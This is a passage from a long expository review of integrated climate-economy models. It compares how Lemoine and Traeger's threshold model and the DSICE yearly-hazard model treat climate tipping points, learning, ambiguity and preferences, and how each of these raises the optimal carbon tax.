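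This is a step hazard, a risk incurred with each advance to a new level, regardless of speed. DSICE, another extension of DICE, uses a state hazard, a risk incurred with each year spent at a given temperature. The rule that past temperatures are safe also assumes that the planner notices a crossing at once. If the signs took decades to appear, reaching a temperature without visible trouble would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

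With a step hazard, the total risk depends only on how high the temperature goes. Suppose the world warms from 0.73 to 2°C and later to 3°C. The chance of surviving the first stretch is 2.27/3.54, and the chance of then surviving the second is 1.27/2.27. Multiplying them cancels the 2.27 and leaves 1.27/3.54, or 36 percent, so the chance of crossing is 64 percent. For any peak temperature P up to 4.27°C:

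Chance of crossing = (P − 0.73) / 3.54

Warming more slowly to the same peak would delay any crossing of the threshold but would not make it less likely. The planner can reduce the total risk only by lowering the peak.

### Why a possible threshold makes a ton more costly

A ton of carbon dioxide does harm in DICE even without a threshold. Lemoine and Traeger show that the chance of tipping next year adds two terms to that harm:

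Added cost = h × (harm of the ton after tipping − harm before tipping) + (rise in h caused by the ton) × (V0 − V1)

The first term, which they call the differential welfare impact, arises because the climate may tip by next year, and a ton already in the air would then do a different amount of harm. This term would exist even if the planner had no influence over the risk. The second term, the marginal hazard effect, exists only because emissions change the risk. One more ton makes next year slightly warmer and a crossing slightly more likely, and the loss from a crossing is the whole difference between V0 and V1.

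The differential welfare impact can also weaken caution. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of an indebted country that expects its creditors to write off part of its debt after a crisis. Each extra euro it borrows then costs it less if a crisis comes, so the country has less reason to avoid one.

In the climate runs, the differential welfare impact is too small to matter. This follows from the hazard formula, in which the ratio of the first term to the second in any year is roughly that year's warming multiplied by the proportional growth of the tipping loss per degree. If the world warms by 0.02°C in a year and the loss grows by half with each degree, the first term is 1 percent of the second.

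A third and larger effect works through V0. The climate responds slowly, so a ton emitted this year does most of its warming later and raises the hazard of crossing the threshold in those years. In Lemoine and Traeger's breakdown of the tax, this effect contributes most, followed by the marginal hazard effect for the current year. Both depend on the planner being able to influence the risk, so a model that fixed the probability of tipping in advance would omit them and produce a tax that is too low.

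### A modest rise in the tax, growing later

Without a possible tipping point, the optimal carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The strongest feedback tipping point raises it to $13.50, and the strongest carbon-sink tipping point to $14. The effect on peak warming is easier to see over the long run, because warming in the model does not peak until well into the next century or later.

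| Tipping point the planner considers | Peak CO2 (parts per million) | Peak warming | Chance of crossing by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 637 | 3.3°C | 73% |
| Feedbacks, sensitivity rises to 4°C | 592 | 3.0°C | 64% |
| Feedbacks, sensitivity rises to 6°C | 560 | 2.8°C | 58% |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 617 | 3.2°C | 70% |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 588 | 3.0°C | 64% |

The peaks are for a world that never tips. The last column applies the formula above to those peaks. In the first row, the result is the risk that a planner unaware of any threshold would run if one existed.

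Even the most cautious policy in the table is more likely than not to cross the threshold. The planner lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points and accepts the rest, because lowering the peak further would cost more than it saves. That choice depends on DICE's discounting and on how much damage tipping does. Damage in DICE rises with the square of warming, so raising climate sensitivity from 3 to 6°C eventually quadruples the damage at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, but that damage is small to begin with.

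The dollar figures come from the working paper, whose abstract gives a near-term tax increase of up to 45 percent. The abstract of *Watch Your Step* confirms that the best policy lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C and that the tax effect grows over time, but it gives no figure for the near-term tax. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, reports the published increase as 25 to 40 percent. The increases to $13.50 (35 percent) and $14 (40 percent) fall within that range.

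An extra $4 a ton changes near-term abatement only modestly. The effect on total abatement is larger because the tax rises by proportionally more later in the century. The proportional effect peaks shortly after 2100 for the feedback tipping point and shortly after 2050 for the carbon-sink tipping point.

The timing differs because the planner has different remedies after each kind of tipping. If feedbacks strengthen while there is still little carbon dioxide in the air, the planner can cut emissions sharply and avoid most of the extra warming. Once concentrations are high, no cut can bring them down quickly, so the same event does much more harm. Weakened sinks are very harmful even early on, because land and oceans can then release more carbon than they absorb for a while, which raises concentrations whatever the planner does. The early tax is therefore slightly higher when the possible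 tipping point would weaken sinks.

Results also depend on the planner's initial beliefs. If the upper limit for the threshold is 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As the limit rises toward 9°C, each step of warming carries less risk, and the policy approaches the one without tipping. So a wider range of possible thresholds reduces abatement here, as in some of the DICE runs on the Atlantic circulation. But a 2011 draft, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger), cites a pollution model by Nicholas Brozović and Wolfram Schlenker in which precaution first rises with the spread of possible thresholds and then falls.

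### How much of the increase comes from learning

Lemoine and Traeger's runs don't isolate the effect of learning on the tax. Their planner learns every year, but the $10 baseline describes a world without tipping, and no run keeps the threshold while turning off the learning. *Social Cost of Carbon Under Stochastic Tipping Points* makes a related criticism of the whole field, that comparing results with and without a tipping point mixes the effect of higher average damage with the effect of risk.

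Wiskich ran the missing comparison in a similar model, with a threshold equally likely to lie at any temperature up to 6°C. The planner knows immediately whether the world has crossed the threshold in one version and never finds out in the other. The initial tax is about 10 percent lower with learning. Both taxes are more than four times as high as in a third version, in which severe damage has a fixed 4 percent probability that policy cannot change. Almost all of the early caution therefore comes from the planner's ability to make tipping less likely, and learning slightly reduces that caution.

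The effect of learning on the initial tax depends on the assumptions. When the risk rises with the square of warming, learning lowers the tax by 18 percent. When tipping is ten times as damaging, learning raises it by less than 1 percent. Wiskich's economy and climate differ from those in DICE, so these percentages can't be applied to Lemoine and Traeger's $13.50. But they show that a threshold can greatly increase early abatement while the prospect of learning about the threshold slightly reduces that abatement.

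Learning has a clearer effect later on. In Wiskich's model, while temperatures are well below the upper limit, finding that the climate has not tipped slows the growth of the tax relative to output. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, also found that learning about climate impacts, or their absence, can separate the carbon price from income growth. According to Wiskich, the difference in their results is small before 2100. Near the upper limit, finding that the climate has not tipped has the opposite effect. Wiskich's formula makes the tax rise without bound as the temperature approaches 6°C, because the planner is certain that the threshold must be just ahead. Wiskich calls this an artefact of the assumption, and the same caution applies to the rising hazard below 4.27°C.

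Learning through warming also does little to help prevent tipping. Either the latest warming was safe, which doesn't establish whether further warming will be, or the climate has already tipped.

Knowing the threshold's location in advance would change the policy far more. In the 2011 draft, a planner who knows where the threshold lies never crosses it if it is at 2.5°C or higher. The temperature rises to just below the threshold and stays there until abatement becomes cheap enough to lower it. If the threshold is too close to the starting temperature, the planner stops trying to avoid it. Lemoine and Traeger described these results as only indicative at that stage. Still, a planner who knows only that the threshold is expected at 2.5°C accepts a substantial chance of crossing it, so research to locate it, which the model does not include, could be very valuable.

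### The edge of the explored range

If temperatures responded to emissions immediately, the highest temperature reached so far would be a natural place to stop. Let ê be the level of emissions that keeps the temperature where it is. A ton above ê warms the world to temperatures not yet explored and may trigger tipping, while a ton below ê only changes how warm the world is within the range the planner knows to be safe. The cost of emitting another ton therefore jumps at ê.

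With invented numbers, suppose a ton just above ê does $60 of expected harm, including the risk of tipping, and a ton just below it does $25. The planner compares these with the cost of avoiding a ton, which falls over the years as technology improves:

- While avoiding a ton costs more than $60, the planner accepts the risk and lets the world warm.
- Between $60 and $25, the planner holds the temperature steady. Going further is too dangerous, and cutting more is not worth the money.
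- Once the cost falls below $25, the planner cuts emissions further and the temperature declines.

The temperature stays at the edge until the cost has fallen from $60 to $25. When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay in warming from their model, with a tipping point that raises climate sensitivity to 5°C, the best policy kept the temperature constant for most of the next century. Learning makes this possible, because a planner who did not know that past temperatures were safe would see no special advantage in staying at the highest of them.

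With the delay restored, the plateau disappears. The temperature depends on emissions over many years, so the planner cannot steer it precisely. It peaks only after the concentration of carbon dioxide has begun to fall. To hold the temperature constant then, the planner would have to raise emissions again, which usually costs more in damage than it saves in abatement. The jump at ê also shrinks, because this year's emissions barely affect next year's temperature and so add little immediate risk; most of the risk they add comes later.

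Inertia does not always remove the plateau. Wiskich's model includes a delay, yet when the planner learns, the temperature stays at its peak from about 2110 to 2230. This may be because warming from a burst of emissions peaks after only 20 years in Wiskich's model, which makes the temperature easier to control, and because tipping multiplies damage more than thirtyfold instead of at most fourfold, which greatly raises the expected damage from warming even slightly past the peak.

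The 2011 draft also left out the delay in warming. In that draft, the strongest feedback tipping point raised the near-term tax by 50 percent and lowered the chance of ever crossing the threshold from 68 to 46 percent. Weaker sinks raised the tax by only 12 percent and lowered the chance to 61 percent. In the 2012 version, weaker sinks had the larger effect on the near-term tax. The two versions also differ in their calibration and in how they represent carbon sinks, so adding the delay may not explain the whole change, but the early tax is clearly sensitive to such choices.

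Inertia in the climate system also makes the highest temperature known to be safe a less secure place to stop. When warming reaches 2°C, people may know that 2°C is safe but already have committed the world to further warming.

### Three thresholds that affect each other

The real climate may have several thresholds, and crossing one could make the next easier to cross. Lemoine and Traeger added this possibility in a conference draft, *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), and in the published paper, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016). The model has three tipping points. One raises climate sensitivity to 5°C, one halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, and one makes economic damage rise with the cube of warming instead of its square. Each may or may not have happened, so the planner faces eight possible worlds, each with a separate problem to solve.

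Each threshold is equally likely to lie at any temperature up to 7.8°C. The higher limit lowers the risk from each threshold, but because there are three, the planner still expects the first crossing at 2.5°C. Warming from 1.0 to 1.1°C carries a risk of about 1.5 percent of crossing any given threshold and 4.3 percent of crossing at least one.

In the draft, the optimal tax in 2015 rises from $5.70 to $11 a ton, and peak warming falls from nearly 4°C to just under 3°C. The published paper also reports that the tax nearly doubles and peak warming falls by about 1°C. Under the hazard formula, the chance of crossing at least one threshold is about 84 percent if warming peaks at 4°C and 69 percent if it peaks at 3°C.

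The doubling starts from a lower base than the 35 to 40 percent increase for a single threshold, so the percentages exaggerate the difference. To avoid counting tipping twice, Lemoine and Traeger removed DICE's smooth allowance for catastrophes, which makes up about half of its damage at 1°C. In dollars, the three thresholds add $5.30 to the 2015 tax, compared with $3.50 or $4 for one strong threshold in the earlier model.

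Taken separately, the damage threshold adds $2.40, the feedback threshold $1.50 and the carbon-sink threshold $1.10. Together they add about 5 percent more than the sum of their separate effects in 2015, and 30 percent more in 2050. Avoiding a ton of emissions because of one threshold also lowers the risk from the other two, so the planner does not need to pay for each reduction separately. But tipping one part of the climate can bring more warming or make warming more harmful, which increases the cost of crossing the other thresholds. This second effect is slightly stronger at first and clearly stronger later.

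The draft also indicates the cost of ignoring a crossing. Suppose governments follow a moderate emissions path this century and tighten policy strongly afterward, but switch to the best policy as soon as the climate tips. This costs $2.7 trillion more than following the best policy from the start. If they ignore the first crossing and respond only to the second, the extra cost rises to $3.9 trillion. These figures measure the value of responding to a crossing after it happens, which can be large even if expecting to learn of it changes policy little beforehand.

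In the draft, delaying the tax until 2050 costs $1.9 trillion, even though the best tax in 2050 is nearly the same as it would have been without the delay. A stable tax therefore does not mean that waiting is cheap. In the published paper, the three thresholds raise the cost of delaying until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All these results use a precise belief about where the threshold lies, but Lemoine and Traeger describe such beliefs as guesstimates. A bet on a fair coin carries a known risk, but if the coin is bent in an unknown way, the bet is ambiguous because the probability of heads is itself in doubt. Many people dislike ambiguous bets more than bets with known risks, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

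To represent ambiguity aversion, Lemoine and Traeger transform V0 and V1 with a concave function before averaging them. This gives more weight to the loss from tipping, while the planner still treats ordinary temperature swings as normal risk. They vary the strength of the aversion from 2, where ambiguity makes no difference, to an extreme value of 100.

Even at 100, the tax in 2015 rises by only 6 percent for a medium-strength tipping point of either kind. By 2050, the increase is 12 percent for feedbacks and 7 percent for sinks. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2°C across the whole range. In the 2011 draft, the strongest aversion tested lowered the chance of ever crossing the threshold by less than 6 percentage points. Lemoine and Traeger's *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) also found that this kind of aversion raises the optimal tax only slightly.

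In these runs the yearly risk of tipping is small, so ambiguity aversion raises the value of reducing it. If the risk were large and costly to reduce, an ambiguity-averse planner might prefer to save the money. Such a planner worries most about tipping happening anyway, and would be even poorer in that case after spending on prevention.

Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, found a larger effect using a different comparison. The premium is how much higher the social cost of carbon is when the planner cannot assign reliable probabilities to tipping than when the planner has complete information. It ranges from 12 to 50 percent. For tipping points below 2.5°C, it is $20 to $40 per ton of carbon equivalent. The two results do not conflict, because Lemoine and Traeger's planner is uncertain about the threshold in both of the cases they compare, so their 6 percent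 measures only the effect of disliking ambiguity, while Titton's premium also includes the effect of the uncertainty itself.

Titton also found that discovering a tipping point early reduces the premium by 9 percent, so a $30 premium would fall to about $27. Better information therefore lowers the carbon price slightly, as it did in most of Wiskich's runs. Titton concludes that abatement in the coming decades is crucial because early discovery may offer only moderate relief.

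Uncertainty about the rest of the model can matter more than uncertainty about where a threshold lies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines published assumptions about population, growth, climate, abatement costs and damage into 100 different models. The researchers found the best emissions path for each model and tested it in all the others. A path's regret in a model is how much worse it performs than the path designed for that model. They then chose the path whose largest regret across the models was smallest.

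That path eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and holds peak warming to 2.2°C on average. If the planner treats all 100 models as equally likely and maximizes expected welfare, net emissions reach zero nearly thirty years later. The path with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, so the case for the faster path does not rest only on concern about the worst case.

Rennels and colleagues find that emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. For a mistake of about 500 billion tons of carbon, the average regret from excess emissions is roughly four times as high, and the maximum regret is fifteen times as high. The main reasons are uncertainty about future emissions and economic growth, and the possibility that warming permanently slows growth. Lemoine and Traeger's planner, by contrast, knows how much damage tipping would do, which may help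 explain why ambiguity aversion changes their policy so little. Rennels and colleagues' result does not come from anticipated learning, because each of their candidate policies is a fixed path that the planner does not revise after finding out which of the 100 models is right.

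## DSICE: tipping as a yearly risk that grows with temperature

In DSICE, every year above 1°C of warming carries some risk of tipping. The risk at a given temperature is as high in the hundredth year as in the first, whereas Lemoine and Traeger assume that temperatures already reached are safe.

DSICE stands for Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and Economy, where "stochastic" means that the model includes random events. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) describes the fullest version. It starts from the 2007 edition of DICE, shortens the time steps from ten years to one, and adds two kinds of random event. Shocks raise or lower productivity, sometimes affecting growth for years, and the climate may tip. Each year the planner sees what has happened so far and decides how much to consume, invest and abate.

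Nine quantities describe the world at any moment in the model, including the capital stock, the carbon in the air and oceans, and the stage that any tipping has reached. Finding the planner's best choices across the possible values of these quantities required solving 366 billion small optimization problems in the largest case, which took a supercomputer less than eight hours. The researchers then simulated 10,000 possible futures in which the planner follows those choices.

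### A yearly risk without memory

Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy* (2015), use this hazard function:

p = 1 − exp( −λ × max{0, T − 1} )

Here p is the chance that tipping begins this year if it has not begun already, T is warming since 1900 in degrees Celsius, and λ sets how steeply the risk rises with warming. For small risks, p is close to λ × (T − 1). The standard value of λ in DSICE is 0.0025, so the yearly risk is about 0.25 percent at 2°C and 0.5 percent at 3°C.

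Harry Clarke and William Reed used a state hazard of this kind in a 1994 model of pollution, in which the chance of a collapse depended only on the current amount of pollutant. Narain and Fisher's model takes a similar approach. Such a hazard is memoryless, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next year does not depend on its age.

The choice between a yearly risk and a pure threshold matters most when the temperature stops rising. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2015) uses a steeper risk that reaches 5 percent a year at 4°C. If the world spends 50 years at that temperature, the chance of tipping is about 92 percent (1 minus 0.95 to the 50th power). With a pure threshold, a world that had reached 4°C safely could stay there for 50 years without added risk.

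Under the steep yearly risk, cooling to 2°C and staying there for 50 years would lower the chance of tipping over that period from 92 percent to 57 percent. With a pure threshold, cooling from a temperature already known to be safe would not reduce the risk.

The total risk in DSICE depends on degrees above 1°C multiplied by years, so a century at 2°C is as risky as 50 years at 3°C. Warming more slowly to the same peak therefore lowers the risk over any fixed period, unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model. But if the temperature stays above 1°C for long enough, tipping becomes almost certain, which means that much of the benefit of abatement comes from delaying it. At a constant 3°C and a λ of 0.0025, the average time before tipping is about 200 years.

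Lontzek and co-authors defend the yearly risk on physical grounds, arguing that natural variability could tip a system earlier or later than its average temperature suggests, even if scientists knew the threshold exactly. They also object that Lemoine and Traeger's rule excludes tipping in any year when the world cools. Cai and colleagues add that the rule leaves out inertia, since heat already building up in the climate system could tip part of it after surface temperatures stop rising.

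Lontzek and colleagues also object to other parts of Lemoine and Traeger's model. The planner in that model is certain that tipping will occur by 4.27°C, but the experts Lontzek and colleagues rely on considered it likely, but not certain, even with long-term warming of 4 to 8°C. Lontzek and colleagues also find it implausible that feedbacks could strengthen all at once. Methane released by warming might increase that warming by up to about 10 percent over a century, and ice sheets take centuries or millennia to retreat.

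The tipping risk in DSICE is memoryless, which is a weakness if the system has a fixed threshold. A thousand years at 2°C without tipping would then be strong evidence that 2°C is safe, but they would not lower the yearly risk in DSICE. Lontzek and colleagues reply that their hazard is compatible with a threshold as long as the temperature keeps rising. This is true of any single path, because a modeler can choose yearly risks that match the chance of crossing a threshold along it. But the same risks do not match a threshold on a path where warming stops, and the planner chooses a policy by comparing such paths.

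### What the planner learns

Each year the planner learns whether tipping has begun. In the 2017 version of DSICE, when tipping begins, the planner also learns how much damage it will eventually do. The model has no threshold for the planner to locate, and the planner never revises λ.

The planner therefore learns nothing new from an uneventful year about how dangerous a given temperature is. If possible tipping raises the carbon tax in DSICE, it cannot be because the planner hopes to locate a threshold. The results support the claim that possible tipping justifies early abatement, but they do not test whether the prospect of learning about a threshold does. The planner does expect to notice tipping and change policy when it happens, but none of the DSICE studies discussed here removes that expectation to measure its effect.

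A more realistic planner would be unsure of λ and learn from experience. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.005, and the world spends 50 years at 3°C without tipping. The chance of this is 90 percent with the lower value and 61 percent with the higher one, so the planner should lower the probability of the higher value only modestly, from 50 to 40 percent.

Cai and colleagues mention this kind of updating as a possible extension. Instead, they solve the model for many values of λ and other parameters. These runs show how much the results depend on λ, but they have the same weakness as Monte Carlo analysis, because the planner in each run knows the true value of λ.

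### From expert opinion to a yearly risk

The value of λ comes from a survey that Elmar Kriegler, Hermann Held and colleagues published in 2009. Kriegler and Held also co-wrote the MIND study on learning about threshold damage. The survey asked climate scientists how likely warming was to trigger various tipping points by 2200 on a low, medium or high path. Fifty-two experts took part, with 9 to 22 answering about each tipping point, and they could give ranges instead of single numbers.

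Lontzek and colleagues used the experts' answers for five tipping points. Two are the melting of Greenland's ice sheet and the breakup of West Antarctica's. In the other three, the Atlantic circulation reorganizes, much of the Amazon rainforest dies, or the El Niño cycle (the recurring warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific) becomes stronger. On the medium path, which reaches 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level by 2200, the experts' probabilities of at least one tipping event ranged from 37 to 100 percent. Lontzek and colleagues capped this range at 90.55 percent, then matched 37 percent to 2°C, the midpoint of 63.78 percent to 3°C, and 90.55 percent to 4°C.

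They then solved for the λ that gives a 63.78 percent chance of tipping by 2200. For that, the yearly hazards must add up to about 1.016, because 1 − exp(−1.016) is 0.638. With a λ of 0.0025, this takes about 406 degree-years above 1°C, or an average of about 2 degrees above that level for two centuries.

The same method gives an average λ of about 0.003 for the low path and 0.0025 for the high one, which Lontzek and colleagues take as a sign that the experts were consistent. Individual views differed much more, especially on the low path, where λ ranges from 0.001 for an optimistic expert to 0.0053 for a pessimistic one. The researchers also left out a lower set of estimates, which weights the survey's answers by expertise and extends the range on the medium path down to 16 percent. Matching 16 percent to the same 406 degree-years would give a λ of about 0.0004, a sixth of the standard value.

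Another problem is that the experts gave probabilities for whole paths of warming, not for individual years. Their answers fit a yearly risk, but they would also fit an unknown threshold that we are more likely to have crossed as the world warms. Lontzek and colleagues accept that some experts may have had a threshold in mind. The survey can therefore help set the overall size of the risk, but the modelers added the assumption that staying at a constant temperature adds risk.

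The choice of experts matters too. In an earlier survey, William Nordhaus asked 19 people for the probability that warming of 3°C by 2090 would permanently destroy a quarter of world output. The average answer was 4.8 percent. The three natural scientists averaged 12.3 percent, while the eight economists who did not specialize in the environment averaged 0.4 percent.

### Separating dislike of risk from dislike of waiting

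Some versions of DSICE also change what the planner wants. In standard DICE, a single number determines both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time. A person can hate gambling and still be willing to save for a richer future, but DICE cannot represent such a person. Larry Epstein, whose 1980 theorem on learning appeared earlier, and Stanley Zin proposed preferences in 1989 that separate the two attitudes. Leaving out population, they work in two steps:

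M = [ E( U′^(1−γ) ) ]^(1/(1−γ))

U = [ (1 − β) C^(1−1/ψ) + β M^(1−1/ψ) ]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

The planner first replaces the uncertain future U′ with M, the certain future that would be equally good. M depends on γ, which measures the planner's risk aversion. Suppose the future will be worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.1, an average of 96. Then M is 94 when γ is 2 and 77 when γ is 10.

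In the second step, the planner combines M with today's consumption, C, using the discount factor β. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures the planner's willingness to shift consumption over time. When ψ is low, a planner who expects future generations to be richer is reluctant to give up consumption for them. When γ equals 1/ψ, a single parameter sets both the planner's attitude to risk and this willingness to shift consumption, as in DICE.

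Changing ψ can greatly affect climate policy even without risk. Without uncertainty, the discount rate on future consumption is roughly the discount rate on well-being plus the growth rate of consumption divided by ψ. If the discount rate on well-being is 1.5 percent a year and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, a ψ of 0.5, as in the 2007 edition of DICE, gives a consumption discount rate of 5.5 percent. Avoiding $100 of damage a century from now is then worth about 50 cents today. With ψ at 1.5, the rate is 2.8 percent and the same benefit is worth about $6.

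Cai and colleagues use a ψ of 1.5 and a γ of 10, in line with most of the financial-market studies they cite, but acknowledge that the data do not settle either number. Any DSICE result that uses these preferences should be compared with a model that has the same preferences and no tipping, because a comparison with standard DICE would attribute the effect of a lower discount rate to tipping.

### Slow damage and the loss of nature

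Lontzek and colleagues keep DICE's preferences, so their study comes closest to isolating the effect of tipping. They assume that tipping eventually reduces world output by 10 percent, with the loss building up evenly over 50 years. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal tax in 2005 from $36.70 to $55.60 per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so this is an increase from $10 to $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. The figures below are per ton of carbon dioxide unless stated otherwise.

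Under the best policy, the chance that tipping has begun is 2.5 percent by 2050, 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200. The extra tax postpones the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. The planner remains cautious as long as tipping has not begun. Once it begins, the tax falls sharply because the planner can no longer prevent it.

Lontzek and colleagues also solved the model for 32 combinations of damage, speed and hazard. Doubling the eventual damage roughly doubled the extra tax. Slower damage lowered the extra tax, so earlier models in which all the damage arrives at once probably set the tax too high. For a rapid, high-impact tipping event, the total tax more than tripled.

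The extra tax grows by about 0.8 percent a year over this century, half as fast as the tax without tipping, so its proportional effect is largest at the start. In Lemoine and Traeger's runs with one threshold, by contrast, the proportional effect grew for decades. Lontzek and colleagues compare the extra tax to an insurance premium and note that tipping could come early, since it had begun by 2038 in 1 percent of their simulated futures. Some economists imitate tipping by making DICE's smooth damage curve steeper, but when Lontzek and colleagues tried this, the extra tax grew faster than the original tax, so this method leaves out much of the case for acting early.

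In the other 2015 study, Cai and colleagues consider damage to nonmarket goods, which people value but do not buy, such as the benefits of a forest beyond its timber. In their model, tipping immediately destroys 5 percent of these goods. They assume that ordinary consumption is a poor substitute for nonmarket goods, which therefore become more valuable as people grow richer and nature does not keep pace.

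This scarcity alone raises the initial tax from $10 to $12. Adding the tipping risk raises it to $20, or $75 per ton of carbon. If tipping also destroys 5 percent of market goods, the tax rises to $42, or $154 per ton of carbon.

The result for nature alone depends almost entirely on how easily other goods can replace it. Nonmarket goods have a weight of only 2 percent in the planner's welfare. When they are easier to replace, losing 5 percent of them lowers total welfare by about 0.1 percent, and the tipping risk raises the tax by less than 3 percent. Cai and colleagues note that researchers have little evidence on substitution, and they present their figures as an illustration rather than a prediction.

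Their hazard is also much higher than the one from the expert survey. A yearly risk of 5 percent at 4°C corresponds to about 1.7 percentage points per degree, nearly seven times the standard rate in the study of slow damage. The chance of tipping by 2100 is about 60 percent, compared with 13.5 percent. Part of the larger tax increase therefore comes from the higher assumed risk of tipping rather than from the treatment of nature.

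### Five tipping points that affect one another

The largest increase comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016), which gives each of the five tipping points its own hazard, duration and damage.

| Tipping point | Expert probability by 2200, medium path | Yearly risk per degree above 1°C | Years for damage to build up | Final loss of world output |
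|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 0.063% | 50 | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 0.188% | 1,500 | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 0.104% | 500 | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 0.163% | 50 | 5% |
| El Niño | 19% | 0.053% | 50 | 10% |

The hazards come from the expert survey, but the damage figures have much weaker support. Cai and colleagues call these figures the most debatable part of their assumptions, because scientists and economists have produced few estimates. All five losses together would reduce output by 38 percent, although the full loss would take more than a thousand years to develop. The expected loss from tipping is only 0.53 percent of output in 2100 and 1.89 percent in 2200.

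In this model, the changes raise the 2010 social cost of carbon from $15 to $116. The best policy then cuts emissions by 56 percent immediately, instead of 18 percent, and ends them by 2050. Warming levels off at about 1.4°C. The chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 is 11 percent, compared with 46 percent if the planner ignores tipping when choosing the best policy.

The new preferences, with a ψ of 1.5 and a γ of about 3.1, account for much of the increase. Cai and colleagues report enough runs to separate the effects:

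| | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| DICE's preferences | $15 | $28 |
| Epstein-Zin preferences | $36 | $116 |

Tipping alone adds $13, and the change in preferences alone adds $21. Together they add $101, so the remaining $67 comes from their interaction. Tipping does most of its damage in the distant future, and a planner with a low discount rate gives that damage far more weight.

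The strict policy depends much more on the planner's willingness to pay for distant benefits than on risk aversion. With the five tipping points included, raising ψ to 1.5 while keeping γ tied to it raises the social cost of carbon from $28 to $104. Then raising γ to 3.1 adds only another $12.

This also helps explain why Cai and colleagues find a much larger increase than Lemoine and Traeger, whose three tipping points nearly double the optimal tax. Cai and colleagues attribute their larger increase to both their tipping points and their preferences. But with DICE's preferences, their five tipping points multiply the social cost of carbon by 1.9, almost the same as in Lemoine and Traeger's model. Although the two models use very different hazards, most of the gap between their main results comes from preferences.

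Interactions among the five tipping points add only $7 on average to the initial social cost of carbon, but they can matter a great deal after the first event. The loss of the Greenland ice sheet, which sends fresh water into the North Atlantic, multiplies the risk to the Atlantic circulation by 2.6. In a simulation where Greenland tips first, the social cost of carbon jumps because the planner has more reason to protect the circulation. It falls steeply once the circulation tips as well. The best response to a tipping event may therefore be more abatement or less, depending on what can still be protected.

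Cai and colleagues varied the speed and damage of all five tipping points together and found carbon prices from $50 to $166. Speed can matter more than size, because an event that cuts output by 2.5 percent within 5 years affects today's price more than one that cuts it by 25 percent over 500 years. The team acknowledges that DICE makes abatement too easy. Its costs for limiting warming to 1.5°C are low, and its planner can cut emissions by more than half at once, even though real power stations last for decades. These assumptions make the recommended path look more achievable than it was, but they have less effect on the estimated harm from another ton of emissions.

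### Adding economic shocks

The 2017 working paper preceded an article that Cai and Lontzek published in 2019. Its benchmark has a single tipping point with a λ of 0.0035. The damage arrives in stages over about 50 years, ending at 2.3, 5 or 7.7 percent of output, each equally likely. Without economic shocks, the social cost of carbon in 2005 is $188 per ton of carbon, or $51 per ton of carbon dioxide.

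Cai and colleagues compare this with a social cost of $94 per ton of carbon ($26 per ton of carbon dioxide) for a planner with the same ψ and no tipping risk. With DICE's lower ψ, it is $37 ($10 per ton of carbon dioxide). The higher ψ therefore multiplies the social cost by about 2.5, and adding tipping risk then doubles it.

Adding shocks to economic growth to the model without tipping instead lowers the social cost of carbon, from $26 to $17. A very risk-averse planner gives great weight to futures with poor growth, which has a similar effect to expecting slower growth. With a ψ of 1.5, slower growth lowers the social cost. When the model includes growth shocks, tipping again doubles the social cost, from $17 to $34.

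An earlier draft shows how easily a change in preferences can be mistaken for an effect of risk. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, reported that economic risk raised the social cost of carbon by 65 percent, from $37 to $61 per ton of carbon. But the $37 comes from a model with DICE's preferences. The 2017 version reports $94 for a planner without economic risk but with the same ψ as in the $61 case. Compared with that figure, economic risk lowers the social cost by about a third.

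In the 2017 paper, Cai and colleagues also consider uncertainty about the damage from tipping. The social cost of carbon rises when the possible damages spread further apart, even if their average stays the same. In one case with rapid tipping and an average loss of 10 percent, it is $95 when the planner knows the loss in advance and $113 when the loss is very uncertain. They suggest that research could lower the social cost by reducing this uncertainty.

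That calculation leaves the average unchanged, but actual research might find that the loss will be 5 percent or 15 percent, and the tax would then fall or rise. It also compares a planner who already knows the damage with one who will learn it only when tipping begins. It does not show what the planner should do today if a research result is due in 20 years, which is the question the MIND study addressed.

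With preferences held fixed in each row, the DSICE results are much closer together than their headline figures suggest:

| Study and damage from tipping | Preferences | Without tipping | With tipping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lontzek and colleagues, slow loss of 10% | DICE | $10 | $15 | 1.5 |
| Cai and colleagues (2015), nature only | DICE risk aversion, nature hard to replace | $12 | $20 | 1.7 |
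| Cai and colleagues (2015), nature and market goods | DICE risk aversion, nature hard to replace | $12 | $42 | 3.4 |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), five tipping points | DICE | $15 | $28 | 1.9 |
| Cai and colleagues (2016), five tipping points | Epstein-Zin | $36 | $116 | 3.2 |
| Cai and colleagues (2017), average loss of 5% | Epstein-Zin | $26 | $51 | 2.0 |

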